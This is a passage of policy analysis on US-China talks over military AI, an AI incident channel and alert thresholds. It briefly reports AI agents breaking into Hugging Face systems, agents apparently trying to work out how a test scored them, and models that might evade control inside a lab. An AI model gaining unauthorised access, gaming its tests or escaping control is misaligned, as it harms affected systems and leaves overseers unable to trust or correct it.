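Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that the two had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in Xinhua's account, Xi spoke more generally about human control and preventing security risks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that the Chinese summary of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

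No written statement from the talks includes the understanding that humans should control military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 understanding was narrower and also lacked a way to check compliance, but the White House put it in writing.

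The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *China-US AI Dialogue Takes the Stage*, a report by Taiwan's United Daily News. Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round. In early December it was unclear whether the November round had taken place, and no public account of its results had emerged. Preparations for the dialogue were part of the trade talks, which gives it regular access to senior officials but may also leave it vulnerable to disputes about tariffs and chips.

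### What would set off an alert?

The incident channel was no clearer. InfoCom's *The US and China Agree on a Channel for AI Incidents* (2026), from Greece, notes that the September announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify an alert or what information the two sides would share. As of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

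Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?*, a post from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, sets out a more demanding plan. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what should happen if a side failed to report. A person involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been short in September and that the governments planned to discuss specific problems in November.

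The analysts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one might follow if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in probably would have met Triolo's threshold if the target had been in China, but it might not have met Chan's.

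Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. California's law requires some of this reporting, but only for one state. China has rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, though a model that evades control inside a laboratory may not count as one.

A hypothetical example shows why domestic reporting matters. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of a serious AI incident in a given year. Its government learns of 60% of such incidents and tells its rival about half of those. If the rival hears nothing all year, it should still estimate a 41% chance that an incident occurred. If the government learned of 90% of incidents and disclosed 90% of those, the estimate would fall to 16%.

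An alert about an attack on the receiving state's own computers would be the easiest to believe, because that state could examine them. It could not check a warning about a loss of control inside the sender's laboratory in the same way. But the sender may not be the first to know about an attack, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. If the victim had been Chinese, the first message on the channel might have been a question from Beijing, and the United States would have needed to show that nobody had ordered the attack. The original transcripts could have helped, because they might have shown the agents trying to work out how a test scored them. But sharing them would also have revealed a lot to China about how the agents worked.

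### Warning, boast or pretext?

At a forum in Hong Kong, several Chinese experts responded in different ways to calls by the Americans Amodei and Altman for more caution in AI development. DonanımHaber's *Chinese Experts Oppose OpenAI and Anthropic's Call to Slow AI*, a secondhand account in Turkish, reports that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University believed AI had already begun helping to improve itself. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace of progress, not appeals from powerful people with interests of their own. Gao Wen, a government adviser on AI, said that development came first, though he supported limits on systems that could change their own goals.

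Xue treated the danger as real, while Gong suspected the motives of people asking for a slowdown. But Gong proposed mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, so he did not reject disclosure.

American export controls add to the suspicion that safety is a pretext. *China-US Dialogue and Cooperation on AI Helps Manage Risks* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, accused the United States of calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Anews reports that the United States has since tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, and that its latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese AI models. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether an American safety warning was also meant to slow Chinese AI.

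There is less evidence that Chinese officials read American disclosures as boasts. Beijing's proposed controls on hacking tools suggest that it takes such capabilities seriously, but it could have learned about them from its own models. Editorials and advisers' public remarks don't reveal how the government privately interprets a particular system card or the Hugging Face reports.

Americans seem to value the talks partly as a source of intelligence. The former officials quoted by Chow argued that they could give Washington insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to take part, but it also gives China a reason to say less.

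Some Americans also doubt that Chinese statements about human control match what China's military is doing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the military had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He supported the understanding between Trump and Xi but wanted clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans. His doubts concern military practice, so they are only indirect evidence of how American officials read Chinese safety tests.

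According to TechRadar, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. A Chinese report that a Chinese model could carry out serious cyberattacks might therefore strengthen the American case for moving faster, even if American experts confirmed every result.
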